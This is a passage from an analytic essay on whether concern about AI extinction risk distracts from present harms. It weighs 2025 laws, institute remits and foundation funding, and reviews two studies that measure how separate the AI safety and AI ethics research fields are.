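All the indicators that rose are hard to interpret because interest in AI as a whole was growing. Suppose a newspaper's coverage of AI increased from 100 articles a year to 300, and its articles on present harms from 60 to 120. Coverage of present harms would have doubled while its share fell from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the focus on extinction would cite the doubling, and critics would cite the falling share. Neither figure shows how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have printed if it had never covered extinction.

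#### Laws and funding since 2025

Later events make the California example less reassuring. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so he had not rejected such laws altogether. But two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires safeguards for users of companion chatbots, and California had therefore dealt with both kinds of risk within a month. In May 2025 the federal government had also enacted the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

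The critics' best example is Britain's AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with a large budget for testing AI had set aside bias, one of the main present harms, in favour of more severe risks. But its new remit included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, and the government gave national security, not extinction, as its reason.

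In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that American officials had removed references to both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from instructions to researchers working with the country's AI safety institute. The two concerns lost support together because the new administration disliked both. President Trump's instruction to give low priority to discrimination cases without proof of intent also had nothing to do with fear of superintelligence.

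European policy supports the distraction argument less than it first appears to. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, until as late as December 2027, while its powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026. But the Commission justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and the burden on business. Companies that wanted fewer rules on hiring software had reason to lobby for a delay whether or not anyone was talking about extinction.

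Foundations also continued to fund work on present harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on areas such as work, education and democracy. This makes a general withdrawal of funding unlikely. It doesn't show that small organisations could raise money as easily as they would have without the concern about extinction, or that governments spent enough on enforcing discrimination law.

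The record of laws and funding is therefore evidence against a large, general distraction from present harms, but it includes at least one plausible local case, the British institute. Showing that fear of extinction led officials to change the institute's remit would require evidence from inside the government, such as budget papers or interviews with those officials.

### Two research fields that rarely meet

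Two teams have measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are as research fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 102,000 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed, according to which keywords matched.

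The team found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. They also measured how many co-author links separated each safety researcher from each ethics researcher. Only 16.9% of these pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the team shuffled the labels at random. This suggests a real but not enormous separation.

Their claim that the links between the fields are unusually fragile is less convincing. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure was 86.4% with randomly shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network. Of authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed. The keyword method may exaggerate this overlap, since a safety researcher who mentions fairness could count as mixed without working on discrimination.

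Co-authorship is also a strict test of contact between the fields because, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, people can read and use each other's work without writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore looked at how researchers in each field write about the other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, some of the latter from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

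A language model gave each paper one score from 1 to 4 for how seriously it discusses the other field's positions, and a second for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The researchers sorted the papers into four groups, leaving out 19 whose full text they could not get.

| Group | What its papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignore the other field or mention it only in passing | 95.4% of the total |
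| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include both fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreements and look for common work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's approach | 32 |

Open hostility is rare in research papers, though it may be common in interviews. About 26 of the 32 confrontational papers came from AI ethics and 6 from AI safety. Some of the 32 argue that concern about extinction distracts from present harms, and others object that fears of losing control assume abilities that AI systems in use often lack.

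About 34% of all the safety papers and 21% of the ethics papers mention the other field but are still counted as disengaged from it. Sorting the papers also took a good deal of judgement. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, at 0.48 for one score and 0.38 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, a procedure that would tend to increase agreement. The exact sizes of the small groups are therefore uncertain, but only a great many errors would overturn the finding that most papers do not engage with the other field.

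The 59 papers that do connect the fields often concern human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. None of the 59 papers deals with making systems robust against attack, while about a fifth of the papers that don't connect the fields do.

#### Does separation mean distraction?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that when two fields work separately, one may rediscover what the other already knows, and problems that belong partly to both can go unnoticed. But two fields can ignore each other without either taking anything from the other. Dentists and heart surgeons seldom write papers together, and this isn't evidence that heart surgery takes attention from dentistry.

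The separation between safety and ethics research may count slightly against the distraction argument. If researchers in the two fields have different training, publish in different places and apply to different donors, one field can grow without taking people or money from the other. However, the fields can still compete for ministers' time or front-page coverage, and neither study measured that.

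We can't tell from paper counts which field gets more attention. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, but those totals depend on which conferences they chose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's nearly equal totals likewise depend on how they assembled their collection. Even if the two fields were equally large, both could be smaller than they would have been without the other.

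A better test would follow people and money over time. Researchers could check whether universities that hired more safety specialists hired fewer people to study discrimination, or whether students who entered safety had previously planned to work on present harms. They could also study sudden changes in funding, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which ended a major source of money for work on extinction. If the two fields compete for the same resources, some of the people who lost that funding should have moved to work on present harms. But the effect would be hard to isolate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month and interest in every kind of AI research rose at once.
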